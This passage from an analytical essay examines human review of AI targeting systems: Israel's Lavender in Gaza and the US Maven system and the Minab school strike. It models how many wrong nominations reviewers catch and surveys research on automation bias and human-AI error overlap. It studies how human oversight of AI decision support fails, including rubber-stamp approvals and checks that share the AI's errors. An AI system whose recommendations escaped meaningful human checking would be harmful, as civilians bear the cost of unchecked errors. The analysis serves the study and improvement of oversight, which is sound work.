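B. seems to have trusted Lavender. "It has proven itself," he said, and he had more faith in a statistical mechanism than in a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He added that the machine "did it coldly" and that this made it easier, as one would expect from moral buffering. He said officers checked Lavender's output for errors at first but stopped once they saw that it was usually right. This resembles the complacency researchers have found among users of reliable automation.

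His testimony fits automation bias less well in other respects, because he doesn't seem to have overestimated the system. He cited the 10% error rate, could describe the most common error, and didn't think that checking the target's sex would catch it. Another source said that it wasn't worth an officer's time to verify a junior militant, and that one had to accept the risk of attacking by mistake. Both men had accepted a known error rate, as their superiors had when they approved the system after seeing the sample.

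Lack of time doesn't fully explain the 20-second checks either. B. said he did dozens of them a day, and even 90 would have taken only half an hour. He had other work, including examining collateral damage, but on these figures he could have spent a few minutes on each name if the procedure had required it.

His superiors made several other decisions. Commanders made every member of the military wing a target and approved the sweeping use of Lavender. On days with few targets, the threshold went down while superiors shouted for more. B. said that the permitted number of civilian deaths started at 15, fell to five after a week, and later rose again. The limit of five made it "really difficult" to attack, he said, because families were at home. The officers' trust in Lavender is unlikely to have fallen and risen with that limit, so policy changes better explain how many houses they could bomb.

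The army also attacked on a large scale without using scores for individuals. By its own figures, 1,329 of its 2,687 targets in the first five days of the war were "power targets", a category that includes residential towers and public buildings. Its spokesman said at the time that the emphasis was "on damage and not on accuracy". Sir David Omand, a former head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, told The National (2024) that if things were going wrong, it was because people had set the wrong rules, not because the machines were malfunctioning. He also warned against jumping to conclusions, since the Israeli military had not let anyone independent examine its systems.

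Orders don't explain everything the soldiers did. If the rule still required one piece of human intelligence and soldiers in the Gaza division used none, they exceeded what the army had authorised. They may have deferred to Lavender, though poor training or haste would have had the same result. Another of +972's sources said he once added about 1,200 people to the tracking system "totally of my own accord" because the number of attacks had dropped. No machine recommended this and no superior ordered it, but he was responding to the army's demand for a steady pace of attacks. It struck him as a serious decision only in retrospect.

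If the officers' accounts are accurate, the policy explanation is the stronger one for the routine approval of junior targets. The technology still mattered, because the army could not have carried out a decision to attack tens of thousands of low-ranking men in their homes without some way of naming and finding them, and the old procedure could handle only a few dozen. Brian Merchant, a technology journalist, told +972 that AI gives armies a rationale for being more violent and careless in pursuing aims they already had. The 90% figure may have worked this way, by letting commanders present a decision to stop checking as a conclusion from data. The people who deferred too readily to the machine may have been the commanders who approved its general use.

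### Records that could settle it

The Israeli army probably has much of the evidence that would decide the question. The most useful document would be the instruction it gave officers when it approved Lavender for general use. If the army told them to confirm only that the target was male, B. followed policy. If it told them to examine the intelligence behind each name and they didn't, his 20-second checks look much more like automation bias, or neglect that his superiors tolerated.

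Investigators could use the system's logs to see how officers reviewed its recommendations, if it recorded who opened each file, what they looked at and how long they took. If the instruction explains officers' behaviour, those under the same instruction should behave alike. If some rejected one name in ten and others rejected none, individual judgement mattered. Investigators could also compare the days before and after a change in the threshold or the civilian limit. An immediate jump in approvals would suggest that policy was responsible, while a gradual decline in checking under an unchanged rule would suggest growing trust in the machine.

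They would also need the original sample, the threshold that applied, and the checkers' definition of a Hamas member. Comparing the names Lavender marked with the people the strikes killed would show how often it was wrong, but only if someone independently identified the dead. The personnel files of officers who rejected targets or worked slowly might show whether officers could refuse in practice. Several of +972's sources complained of pressure to find more targets, and none of them described an officer who rejected one.

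## What do operators of the American Maven system do?

American officers work on targets in the Maven Smart System, software from the data company Palantir that combines intelligence, proposed targets and strike plans. It grew out of Project Maven, the Pentagon AI program that Air Force general Jack Shanahan led from 2017. The US military relied on the system in the air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. On the first day, American missiles destroyed an elementary school in the city of Minab. According to leaks from a Pentagon inquiry, one cause was that staff had counted on Maven to detect mistakes in their intelligence.

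### From a detection to a target

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated Maven in a video that Palantir posted in March 2026. Lyngaas writes in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that the software identifies possible targets and moves them into a "workflow" for military leaders to consider. Stanley said that staff used to do this in eight or nine systems and had to move detections between them by hand. A detection is something, such as a possible rocket launcher, that software has marked in an image or other data but that is not yet a nomination.

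According to the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), Maven takes in data from surveillance, sensors, logistics and intelligence and can show it to commanders on a dashboard. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson says Maven has more than 179 data feeds. Nobody can watch that many, so the operator depends on the software to select what to display and rarely learns what it left out.

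During the planning for Iran, Maven suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. It can also recommend weapons, and AI tools help assess the damage after a strike. One program can therefore support nearly every step of the process used to nominate Christo. This saves much copying, but a mistake in a target's first entry can carry over to every later screen.

The military later added large language models, including Anthropic's Claude, and accounts of what they do differ. Lyngaas's sources say that tools like Claude have sifted data to flag potential targets for commanders. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes a smaller role, in which Claude scans and summarises relevant documents, and says such models are far from able to make targeting decisions. These roles may differ less than they seem to, because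 a summary that mentions one building and omits another influences which of them an analyst will look at.

People still have to approve each target, whether or not AI proposed it. A three-star general or admiral usually gives the approval after the legal review. Anthropic forbids the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons, but that rule would not exclude the work Claude reportedly did in Maven, because a human was in the loop. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over such limits went to court.

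### How many targets can they handle?

The best-known figures for Maven's speed measure different things, and one of them measures staffing. In a 2024 study of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, Emelia Probasco, one of the researchers who compared Patriot with Aegis, reported that about 20 people using Maven could do targeting work that had taken more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If most of the 2,000 were moving data from one system to another, the main thing the Army loses by doing without them is a chance to catch outdated records, since someone who copies a record by hand also reads it and may notice that it is ten years old.

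Manson reports that the system could process around 1,000 targets a day before the military added language models, and 5,000 afterwards, though processing a target does not mean attacking it. General Michael Kurilla, a former head of Central Command (Centcom), the American headquarters for the Middle East, said its system let the command attack over 1,000 targets every 24 hours, with capacity for more. In the war with Iran, American forces hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day and 5,500 by 11 March, an average of about 400 a day after the first.

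So Maven could supply far more candidate targets than American forces attacked. In principle, this surplus should make it easier to reject a doubtful one. It could also make the people who check targets look like the slowest part of the operation.

Manson describes an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the system at first but came round to it. He eventually found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared on his screen, with little idea why the system had flagged them.

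The operator's clicks alone would not have launched a strike. But if the people after him assumed he had examined each target, his acceptance gave them a reason to look less closely. GZERO Media's summary of Manson's account does not include how many of the targets he accepted were wrong, so we can't tell whether he trusted the system too much. He couldn't see the reasons for a detection, so he had to judge it by the system's general record, which may be a poor guide when the weather changes or the enemy improves its camouflage.

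Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%. At 60% accuracy, an operator who accepted every identification would pass on two wrong ones in every five.

These figures are old, and Maven has changed so much since then that they may understate what it can do now. They also cover only object recognition. In Minab, a satellite could photograph the building clearly, but the mistake was about what people used it for.

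### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school stood on land that was once part of a naval base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. According to the Washington Post's analysis of satellite images, a wall had separated the school from the base since 2015, and the school had its own entrances by early 2016. The New York Times (2026) found that the watchtowers near the building were gone and that the school had blue and pink walls and a sports field painted on the asphalt.

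President Trump at first suggested that Iran itself might have attacked the school with Tomahawk cruise missiles, which Iran does not have. A preliminary Pentagon inquiry found in March that the United States was responsible.

Counts of the dead differ. The Washington Post says Iranian state media reported at least 175, while CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* cites state media for at least 168 children and 14 teachers, or 182 people. The prosecutor in Minab gave a final toll of 156 in early April. DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, lists them as 120 students, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a technician from a nearby clinic and the unborn child of a pregnant teacher. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) cites Drop Site News's count of at least 156, also with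 120 children and 26 teachers. A Bloomberg report, published by The Straits Times as *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, puts the toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children.

The later counts are close to each other and lower than the first ones, which makes a figure of about 156 more plausible. But Drop Site may have used the prosecutor's list, so the two counts may not be independent.

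### Did people or AI make the mistake?

Albergotti's sources, who were former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, blamed the humans who gather intelligence and compile target lists. They said a fixed site like the Minab base would have been on a list the military had built up over decades, whereas AI mostly helps find unknown or moving targets. Analysts had failed to recognise changes in satellite images, and had either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database, although Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since a closer look at the images or an internet search could have prevented it.

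That is probably true of an AI told to search the internet and compare old images with new ones, but it doesn't follow that Maven was doing this. The Washington Post's sources could not say whether the school was among the hundreds of sites the military added in the weeks before the war. A former senior official thought the school had probably been on a list already and warned against assuming that Maven or generative AI was to blame.

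In September, Bloomberg reported on the Pentagon's internal inquiry after speaking to more than two dozen current and former officials. According to the summary in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, officials blamed flawed intelligence, old images, cuts to the staff who protect civilians, and the order for an overwhelming air assault, which left less time to finalise targets. They also said that some Centcom personnel had relied too heavily on AI, especially Maven, and had expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data in the system or for detecting faulty intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had caused the strike.

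This is compatible with most of what Albergotti's sources said. People classified the building wrongly, possibly long before Maven existed. But if Centcom's staff then skipped a check because they thought the software would do it, they made an error of omission by taking the lack of an alert as a sign that the target was sound.

The evidence for such over-reliance is more direct than for Gaza, because investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike. But it has reached the public only through anonymous officials, some of whom may prefer an explanation that puts part of the blame on a contractor.

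In July, CNN's sources had described something close to the opposite, according to Aydogan (2026), *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*. They said the Pentagon's platform for developing targets contained alerts that some information was old and needed rechecking, but commanders who wanted to move quickly set these alerts aside. Two sources said this directly contributed to the strike on the school.

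Both accounts could be true, even though a commander who overrides a warning isn't deferring to the machine that produced it. The alerts were about the age of the records, whereas the staff reportedly expected Maven to detect when a record was wrong. An alert about age is also easy to dismiss if it applies to a large part of the list. CNN reported that much of the intelligence for the war's first targets was more than ten years old, so the warning on the Minab record may not have stood out.

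### One old record, many readers

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains the main American target database. Each site has a number, and an agency is responsible for keeping its entry current. According to one of the Washington Post's sources, either the DIA or Centcom's intelligence staff was probably responsible for Minab's entry.

An analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed and recorded it in a digital intelligence tool. But the tool had no link to the target database, so the note never reached the commanders. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, adds that the database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

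The wrong entry could mislead everyone who relied on it, so each of them might work carefully and still approve an attack on a school. An analyst who opened the file would see the site listed as a military facility. Maven would rank it as one based on its data, and a language model would summarise it that way. Daitzman warns in *When a Guess Becomes a Target* that such a model can turn stale data into a plausible summary. The lawyer would then consider whether the commander could attack a military facility, and the commander would see that everybody agreed.

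Suppose three reviewers look at different evidence, and each would overlook a school wrongly listed as a target one time in 10. If their mistakes are independent, all three will overlook it one time in 1,000. But if they all read only the same entry, they will all overlook it every time. Adding a fourth reviewer or a more capable model won't help unless it has another source of information.

Albergotti's sources said that, under military procedure, human reviewers look over targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice an anomaly, they normally ask for a computer-vision check, which compares satellite images for changes. It is unclear whether anyone asked for this check at Minab.

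Combined with Bloomberg's account, this suggests that the image comparison would run only if a person already suspected a problem, while some of the staff expected software to alert them to problems. If so, neither the staff nor the software was set up to check for problems that nobody had noticed yet.

Other checks failed or may not have taken place. The Decoder mentions an optional procedure called target vetting, which tests the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable to skip this for the first day of a new campaign, but it is unclear whether Centcom used it for Minab. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* cites officials who told Bloomberg that no member of a civilian-harm team had reviewed the site. CNN reported that Centcom's team had shrunk from ten people to one.

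Old images may not explain the mistake either. According to Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, the New York Times found that targeting officials had used satellite images about seven years old that did not show the school. But images from 2019 should have shown it, because commercial images from 2018 showed bright paint and a football field. The officials' images may have been older than reported or covered only part of the site. Otherwise, the officials had evidence of a school and didn't recognise it, so newer images might not have helped.

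The operators were certainly in a hurry. Preparing a target list used to take staff hours, and Maven cut much of that work to minutes. But a school that has stood in the same place for years doesn't require a last-minute check. Spending ten minutes on each of the first day's 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 analysts. Ten minutes might not be enough to interpret a difficult image, but it is enough to search public maps and listings.

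CNN's sources said analysts updated mobile and more threatening targets first and left many fixed ones largely unverified. This order makes sense for missile launchers, which may move within hours, but it means a fixed building can go years without an update while its use changes.

After the strike, Palantir gave Maven a function that rechecks the underlying intelligence and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that it had already identified some anomalies. This suggests that software could have done more checking than it was doing in February, though it doesn't prove that Maven caused the mistake. The new function could catch a case like Minab if it has access to the analyst's note or a public map. If it only checks the target database for contradictions, it will miss an old entry that is consistent with the rest of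 the data.

Shanahan told the Washington Post that the biggest challenge is supplying a model with current, accurate data, and that he had been saying so since Maven's early days. According to The Decoder, he also said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, and that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism. An army that lets targeting skills weaken will struggle to supply reviewers who can contradict a machine's recommendations.

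### Questions from Congress

In March, more than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and asked how far the military had used AI in its strikes on Iran and whether it would investigate the attack on the school as a war crime. Around the end of April, Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee that humans make the decisions and "AI is not making lethal decisions".

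The leaked findings don't contradict him. None of the sources claims that Maven ordered or launched the attack, and American procedure requires a commander to approve every target. But his statement would be just as true if the commander had read only a summary from Maven. The members of Congress wanted to know how AI had influenced the decision, and saying who made it doesn't answer that.

Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Minab strike supports their warning, although an old record and haste could have led to the same approval without any AI.

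The Pentagon gave its inquiry to a general from outside Centcom, who submitted a first draft of the report in April. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that Centcom then held on to it. His sources also said the military had not ordered the detailed intelligence review that almost always follows a noteworthy strike. A US official replied that the inquiry was meant to replace that review, and that the report needed more work because the failures went back years.

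In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections, although officials described it as all but complete for months. The Pentagon said the investigation was ongoing. Draft defence bills in the House and Senate contain provisions to force the report's release. On 22 November, 72news.ru (2026), a Russian news site relaying a report in The Atlantic, wrote that the reasons for the strike were still not public.

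A UN-backed mission reported in September that it had found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime by launching indiscriminate attacks, including the one on the school. This finding doesn't establish what part Maven played in the strike.

There is therefore still no published American finding about AI's role. The leaks indicate that some staff expected Maven to catch mistakes, that it didn't catch this one, and that investigators considered the staff's reliance on it a contributing cause. They don't establish whether Maven nominated the school, what it displayed about the site, or whether anyone would have looked more carefully without it.

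### Which AI, in which strike?

Claude may not be the only language model that the American military has used near its targeting process. Daitzman writes that a sworn declaration involving Elon Musk's company xAI and the campaign against Iran describes the use of AI close enough to targeting workflows to blur the boundary between machine assistance and human judgement. He adds that the reporting and public record do not establish that xAI's Grok selected targets, authorised strikes or fired weapons.

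A model described as close to a targeting workflow might, for example, summarise reports for a planner or rank buildings for attack. It could do harm in the first role by leaving out the one sentence that identified a building as a school, and in the second by moving the school up the list. We don't know which task Grok had, so we can't say how much it could have influenced an operator. The declaration is also no evidence that Grok had any part in the Minab strike.

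The military may not always know when it has used AI. In *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, Hehir (2026) says that when the Pentagon was pressed about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, it answered that it was not possible to determine whether AI had played a part. Her article is an opinion piece and only paraphrases the answer, so it's unclear whether the military kept no records or kept records that didn't separate what software did from what people did.

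If the answer was accurate, neither critics nor officials can show whether AI has made errors more or less common. Albergotti compares military AI to self-driving cars, which he says have far fewer fatal accidents than human drivers even though a single crash can turn the public against them. Researchers can compare those accident rates because they know which cars were driving themselves. To find out whether Maven makes strikes more accurate, the Pentagon would similarly have to know which strikes it contributed to and how many of them hit the wrong target.

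Operators would have the same difficulty. The artillery targeter could not learn which detections to distrust from a record that noted only that AI was used, because almost every American target may now pass through Maven at some stage. He would need to know whether the software had misread an image, repeated an old entry or left out a warning, since each error requires a different check.

Cohen's sources said that Centcom restricted access to the interviews from the Minab inquiry to a handful of officers, while other commanders who could have used the information were still launching strikes on Iran.

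## How many errors can a human reviewer catch?

To judge a human check, we need to know how many nominations were wrong and how many of those the reviewers rejected. Neither the leaks about Minab nor the officers' accounts from Gaza include these two figures. A small model, using only invented numbers, can show how they work together.

### Where wrong nominations come from

Suppose an army is looking for 30,000 fighters among 1,000,000 adults. Its classifier finds 90% of the fighters and correctly clears 99% of everyone else. It therefore flags 27,000 fighters, but 1% of the other 970,000 people is 9,700, so it flags 36,700 people in all and 26% of them are civilians. Its precision, the share of nominations that are correct, is only 74%. (The total is close to the 37,000 people Lavender reportedly marked, but with invented inputs this is no evidence of Lavender's accuracy.)

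The classifier makes so many errors because civilians outnumber fighters 32 to one. If the army had tested it on equal numbers of fighters and civilians, the measured precision would have been 99%. If only 3,000 of the million adults were fighters, the same classifier would flag 12,670 people, 79% of them civilians.

Lowering the threshold makes this worse. If, at a lower threshold, the classifier finds 95% of the fighters but clears only 97% of the civilians, it flags 1,500 more fighters and 19,400 more civilians. About half the names on the longer list are wrong, including 93% of the new ones. An officer who lowers the threshold because he has run out of targets is therefore choosing from a group with much lower precision than the list as a whole.

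### What review removes

The catch rate is the share of wrong nominations that a reviewer rejects. If the system makes *N* nominations, then

wrong approvals = *N* × (1 − precision) × (1 − catch rate)

At 90% precision, 100 of 1,000 nominations are wrong. Reviewers who catch half of these errors still approve 50 wrong nominations, and those who catch 10% approve 90. The table gives the number of wrong approvals per 1,000 nominations at three levels of precision, including that of the classifier above.

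| Precision | No review | Catch rate of 10% | Catch rate of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73.6% | 264 | 238 | 132 |
| 90% | 100 | 90 | 50 |
| 99% | 10 | 9 | 5 |

An army can therefore sometimes protect more people by improving the targeting system, or refusing to use a poor one, than by improving human review.

Reviewing 1,000 nominations takes 5.6 hours at 20 seconds each, the time one officer reported for Lavender. At 30 minutes each, it takes 500 hours, or about 63 eight-hour shifts. If the quick review catches 10% of errors and the slow one catches 50%, then at 90% precision the slow review takes 494 more hours and prevents 40 more wrong approvals, or about 12 hours of work for each. That seems like little work if the alternative is killing a family by mistake. At 99% precision, the same extra work prevents only four more wrong approvals, or about 124 hours for each. Commanders will then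 be more tempted to cut the review, although each mistake is just as deadly.

The formula leaves out the correct nominations that reviewers reject. *EduPanel* (2026) tested experts who checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings with planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. Of 1,000 nominations at 90% precision, 100 would be wrong, and reviewers with the same rates would reject 44 of those along with 90 of the 900 correct ones. About two-thirds of their rejections would be mistaken, so a commander might call them obstructive even though they had cut wrong approvals by 44%.

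### When the file contains the mistake

A reviewer catches an error only if she has evidence that would expose it, notices that evidence, and rejects the nomination. The catch rate is the product of the success rates at these three steps. If the available evidence would expose half of the errors, and she notices 60% of those and rejects 80% of the ones she notices, she catches 24% of all errors. With the same evidence, more time may help her notice more errors, but she still can't catch more than half.

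When the file attributes a militant's phone to his brother, for example, a reviewer can't discover the error by rereading the calls. If all errors were like this, she would catch none except by rejecting nominations at random. An officer who rejects every tenth name without looking catches 10% of the errors and rejects 10% of the correct nominations. A catch rate is therefore evidence of judgement only if it is higher than the rate at which the reviewer rejects correct nominations, as it was in *EduPanel*.

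Even an accurate reviewer can miss every error an AI system makes. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) uses "opportunity" for cases where the person is right and the AI wrong, and "risk" for cases where the AI is right and the person wrong. The size of each depends on how much their errors overlap. Suppose that, out of 1,000 nominations, the system judges 900 correctly and a reviewer working alone judges 800 correctly. If their errors are independent, she will judge about 80 of the system's 100 errors correctly. If the same confusing cases mislead both, she may get all 100 wrong. Her accuracy is 80% either way, so an army can't use an ordinary test of her skill to work out how many of the system's errors she would catch.

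Human and AI errors often seem to overlap to some degree. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that people and language models tended to make the same errors. The tendency was strong on a set of forecasting questions and more modest on a set of social-science studies. A targeting analyst and a DSS that read the same intercepts probably have more errors in common than a forecaster and a chatbot do.

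### Do people improve on the machine?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports differences in performance as Hedges' *g*, which is measured in standard deviations so that researchers can average results from different tasks. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better (*g* = −0.23). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's output, as in targeting.

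People and AI together did better than either alone when people were better at the task than the AI (*g* = 0.46), and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and her co-authors describe, the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People identified 55% of fake hotel reviews correctly on their own and 69% with the AI's help, so they would have done better to follow it every time. With photographs of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust their own answer. If so, an army that buys a DSS because it outperforms human analysts should expect little from the analysts' corrections.

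In *AutoAnalysis*, the same team (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) updates this work using AI agents that find studies, read them and extract the results. The update covers 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them absent from the earlier analysis. People working with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments also tested the AI alone. The team checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the agents may have made mistakes that nobody has found.

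These averages don't measure how well a check protects people, because accuracy usually counts refusing a correct target as equal to approving a wrong one. Suppose reviewers see 1,000 nominations, of which 100 are wrong. They catch 50 of the wrong ones and refuse 100 of the 900 correct ones. They make 850 correct decisions, while approving everything would have produced 900. An experiment would therefore report that review lowered accuracy, although it halved the number of strikes on the wrong people.

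In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) work out when a person and a machine together outperform either alone. If the final decision always follows the two when they agree, the pair outperforms the machine only if the person corrects more errors than she introduces. Likewise, the pair outperforms the person only if the machine corrects more errors than it introduces. In the clinical cases they analysed, a machine that was far better than its users could prevent any joint gain because the users corrected it less, a problem they call the dominance trap. They also found that a pair could outperform both members despite some automation bias, as long as the two tended to make different mistakes.

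*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) is an encouraging exception to the averages. A default judgment is a court ruling against someone who didn't respond to a lawsuit. Reviewers checked whether such cases met the legal requirements. Alone, they did worse than the AI assistant on every requirement, but with its help they did better than it on most. They followed some of its wrong recommendations but caught most of its mistakes. Presumably they could check its answers against the court documents, which a targeting analyst who has only the system's summary can't do.

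### Can a required check do harm?

Green (2021), a scholar of public policy, surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the required oversight. He also argued that requiring it makes matters worse, because it legitimizes faulty systems and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm those systems cause.

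Few governments would openly defend striking everyone on a list that is 26% wrong. Suppose one requires an officer to approve each name, and the officers catch 10% of the errors. In the model, they approve 974 of every 1,000 nominations, and 238 of those approvals (24%) are wrong. The check removes 26 wrong nominations, but if the government would not have used the system without it, the check also makes the 238 wrong approvals possible. When one of them becomes a scandal, the officer who signed it is easier to blame than the people who bought the system.

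The best evidence against the first part of Green's argument comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined call workers' decisions there when a fault in a risk-assessment tool caused it to display wrong scores. Workers saw a score from 1 to 20 before deciding whether to investigate a family. They followed the tool's recommendation less often when the displayed score was wrong, even in the highest-scoring cases, where they needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

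In addition to seeing the score, these workers knew what the caller had said and could look up the family's records, including the correct data that the tool had miscalculated. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) attributes their better-informed decisions to this access. The study shows that people can resist a bad score in real work, even when the rules make resistance inconvenient. It does not establish how many children they protected, because a "wrong" score was one that differed from what the model would have calculated with correct inputs, and the differences were often small.

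*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) likewise points to cases in which operators found a system's errors, and tries to define what effective oversight needs. It also notes the irony that an organisation adopts a machine to overcome its experts' weaknesses, then asks the same experts to supervise the machine.

Another reply is that military review has several layers, but this is a strong answer only if each layer has its own evidence. According to Global Security Review's *Why the first AI war is still a human struggle*, analysts verify the intelligence, lawyers review the strike and a commander decides. At Minab, an old database entry could mislead all of them.

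Green would make "institutional oversight" the main safeguard instead of the human in the loop. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it and provide evidence that the proposed human check works, and the public would then have to approve it through a democratic process. Armies can't publish everything about a targeting system, but they could tell a legislative committee with security clearance what catch rate they have measured, or that they have never measured it.

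### Giving reviewers other evidence

A reviewer is most likely to catch errors like the misattributed phone by checking with a source that doesn't depend on the system's data. Suppose an informant who knows the family would wrongly confirm one in five mistaken nominations. Asking him would catch 80% of them, whereas rereading the calls would catch none. A second informant helps only if he isn't repeating the same rumour. The Israeli army reportedly required this kind of check for Lavender's predictions and relaxed the requirement when the war began. Finding a human source can take days and may endanger that person, and an army won't have one for every name on a list of thousands.

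Another proposal, from War on the Rocks, is to use a second AI as a "live red team" that would keep testing targeting recommendations against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. It could work quickly and might notice a precedent or a nearby hospital that a tired officer would miss. But if it reads the same records as the first system, it may well repeat its mistakes. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* tested whether language models would err differently from people when asked to correct human errors, argue the opposite or use other information. Only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task produced errors that were negatively correlated with human errors.

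*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI model that checked financial drafts, some containing one planted wrong figure, and could look up lines in the company's statements. With a single lookup, it caught a third of the errors. In one experiment, the model fixed the wrong figure in all 20 reviews where it looked up a line that exposed it. This result doesn't apply directly to people, but a red team with access to a public map would similarly have had a better chance at Minab than one that could only reread the target database.

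### Helping reviewers notice errors

The software could hide its score until the analyst has recorded her own judgement, so that her view is independent. In *EduPanel*, experts could revise their own ratings of videos after seeing the AI's. They changed 21% of their ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right, so they mostly kept their own view, even when the AI could have helped them. Judging first didn't protect the civilians in Holbrook's drone simulation. Judging first also takes longer, because the analyst has to read the evidence before the software shows her where to look.

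An army could measure its reviewers' catch rate directly by planting false nominations. With 100 of them, it could estimate the rate to within about ten percentage points. If it planted one in every 20 nominations, it would need 2,000 nominations in total. Planted nominations might also keep reviewers alert, since people seem to check more when a system's accuracy varies. But they must resemble the system's real mistakes. Reviewers who catch a planted nomination because it places a man in two cities at once may still miss a phone listed under the wrong name. The army would also need a reliable way to stop a planted nomination from becoming a strike when a reviewer approves it.

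Evidence is mixed on whether it helps to show reviewers how confident the system is. A review cited by Jovchevski and colleagues found more automation bias when users don't learn the system's confidence in each case, but in the 2024 meta-analysis, displaying it made no significant difference to performance. Confidence might be more useful for deciding which nominations to review. Suppose 60 of the 100 errors are among the 200 nominations the system is least sure of. Reviewing only those for 30 minutes each takes 100 hours and, at a catch rate of 50%, stops 30 wrong strikes. Reviewing all 1,000 stops 50 but takes five times as long. However, reviewing only the 200 misses the 40 errors among the nominations the system is more confident about. A school that an old record lists as a military building might well be one of them.

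It is harder to tell whether explanations help. The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant effect. The 2026 update found that people gained more from AI when it explained its output, but it measured that gain against people working alone. If an AI is usually right, any feature that makes people follow it more often will raise their average score, even if they also follow more of its mistakes. Jovchevski and colleagues cite studies in which explanations did not consistently stop people from accepting wrong suggestions and sometimes made them accept more. However, extra detail seemed to make the Israeli military personnel more thoughtful.

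The content of the explanation probably matters. "High score because of contact with known militants" gives an analyst a reason to agree, while "Building classified from an image taken in 2013" gives her something to check. To find out whether an explanation helps, researchers should separately measure how often people accept right and wrong nominations, because a single accuracy figure can hide an increase in wrong approvals.

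Jovchevski and colleagues propose two more tools for tasks without severe time pressure. A Reflection Machine prompts the user with questions, such as why the system made a recommendation or what other explanation would fit. A defeater is a warning that a particular output may be unreliable, so that the user has to consult other evidence. Warnings become less useful when people get used to them or receive too many at once. Kahn and colleagues describe the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, when ice disrupted the speed readings and the autopilot switched off. The pilots then received so many alerts that they struggled to recognise that the aircraft was stalling. The alerts about old records before the Minab strike may also have been too common to be useful.

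*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* reports that training has an inconsistent record too. Knowing that a system is fallible may not be enough. Kahn and colleagues describe how Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, tested the company's Autopilot in 2016 and became so comfortable with it that he drove past his exits while busy with emails and calls, even though he knew this was not a recommended use.

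Training on a system's particular errors could work better. An analyst who has learned that a system confuses relatives with the same name can check for that mistake, while one who has only heard a lecture on automation bias just knows to be careful. A software update can make that training out of date. After comparing several accidents, Kahn and colleagues recommend qualification standards and, in some cases, requalification. Two of the accidents were the Boeing 737 Max crashes of a Lion Air flight in 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in 2019, which killed 346 people. New software contributed to both crashes, and Boeing had not explained the change well to pilots.

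How an army rewards its analysts may matter as much as how it trains them. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a study by Skitka and others in which people made fewer automation errors when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance, but not when they were accountable for a different part of the task. Pilots in a similar study showed no significant effect. An army that judges its analysts by how many targets they produce should judge them by their accuracy instead.

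### Time and volume

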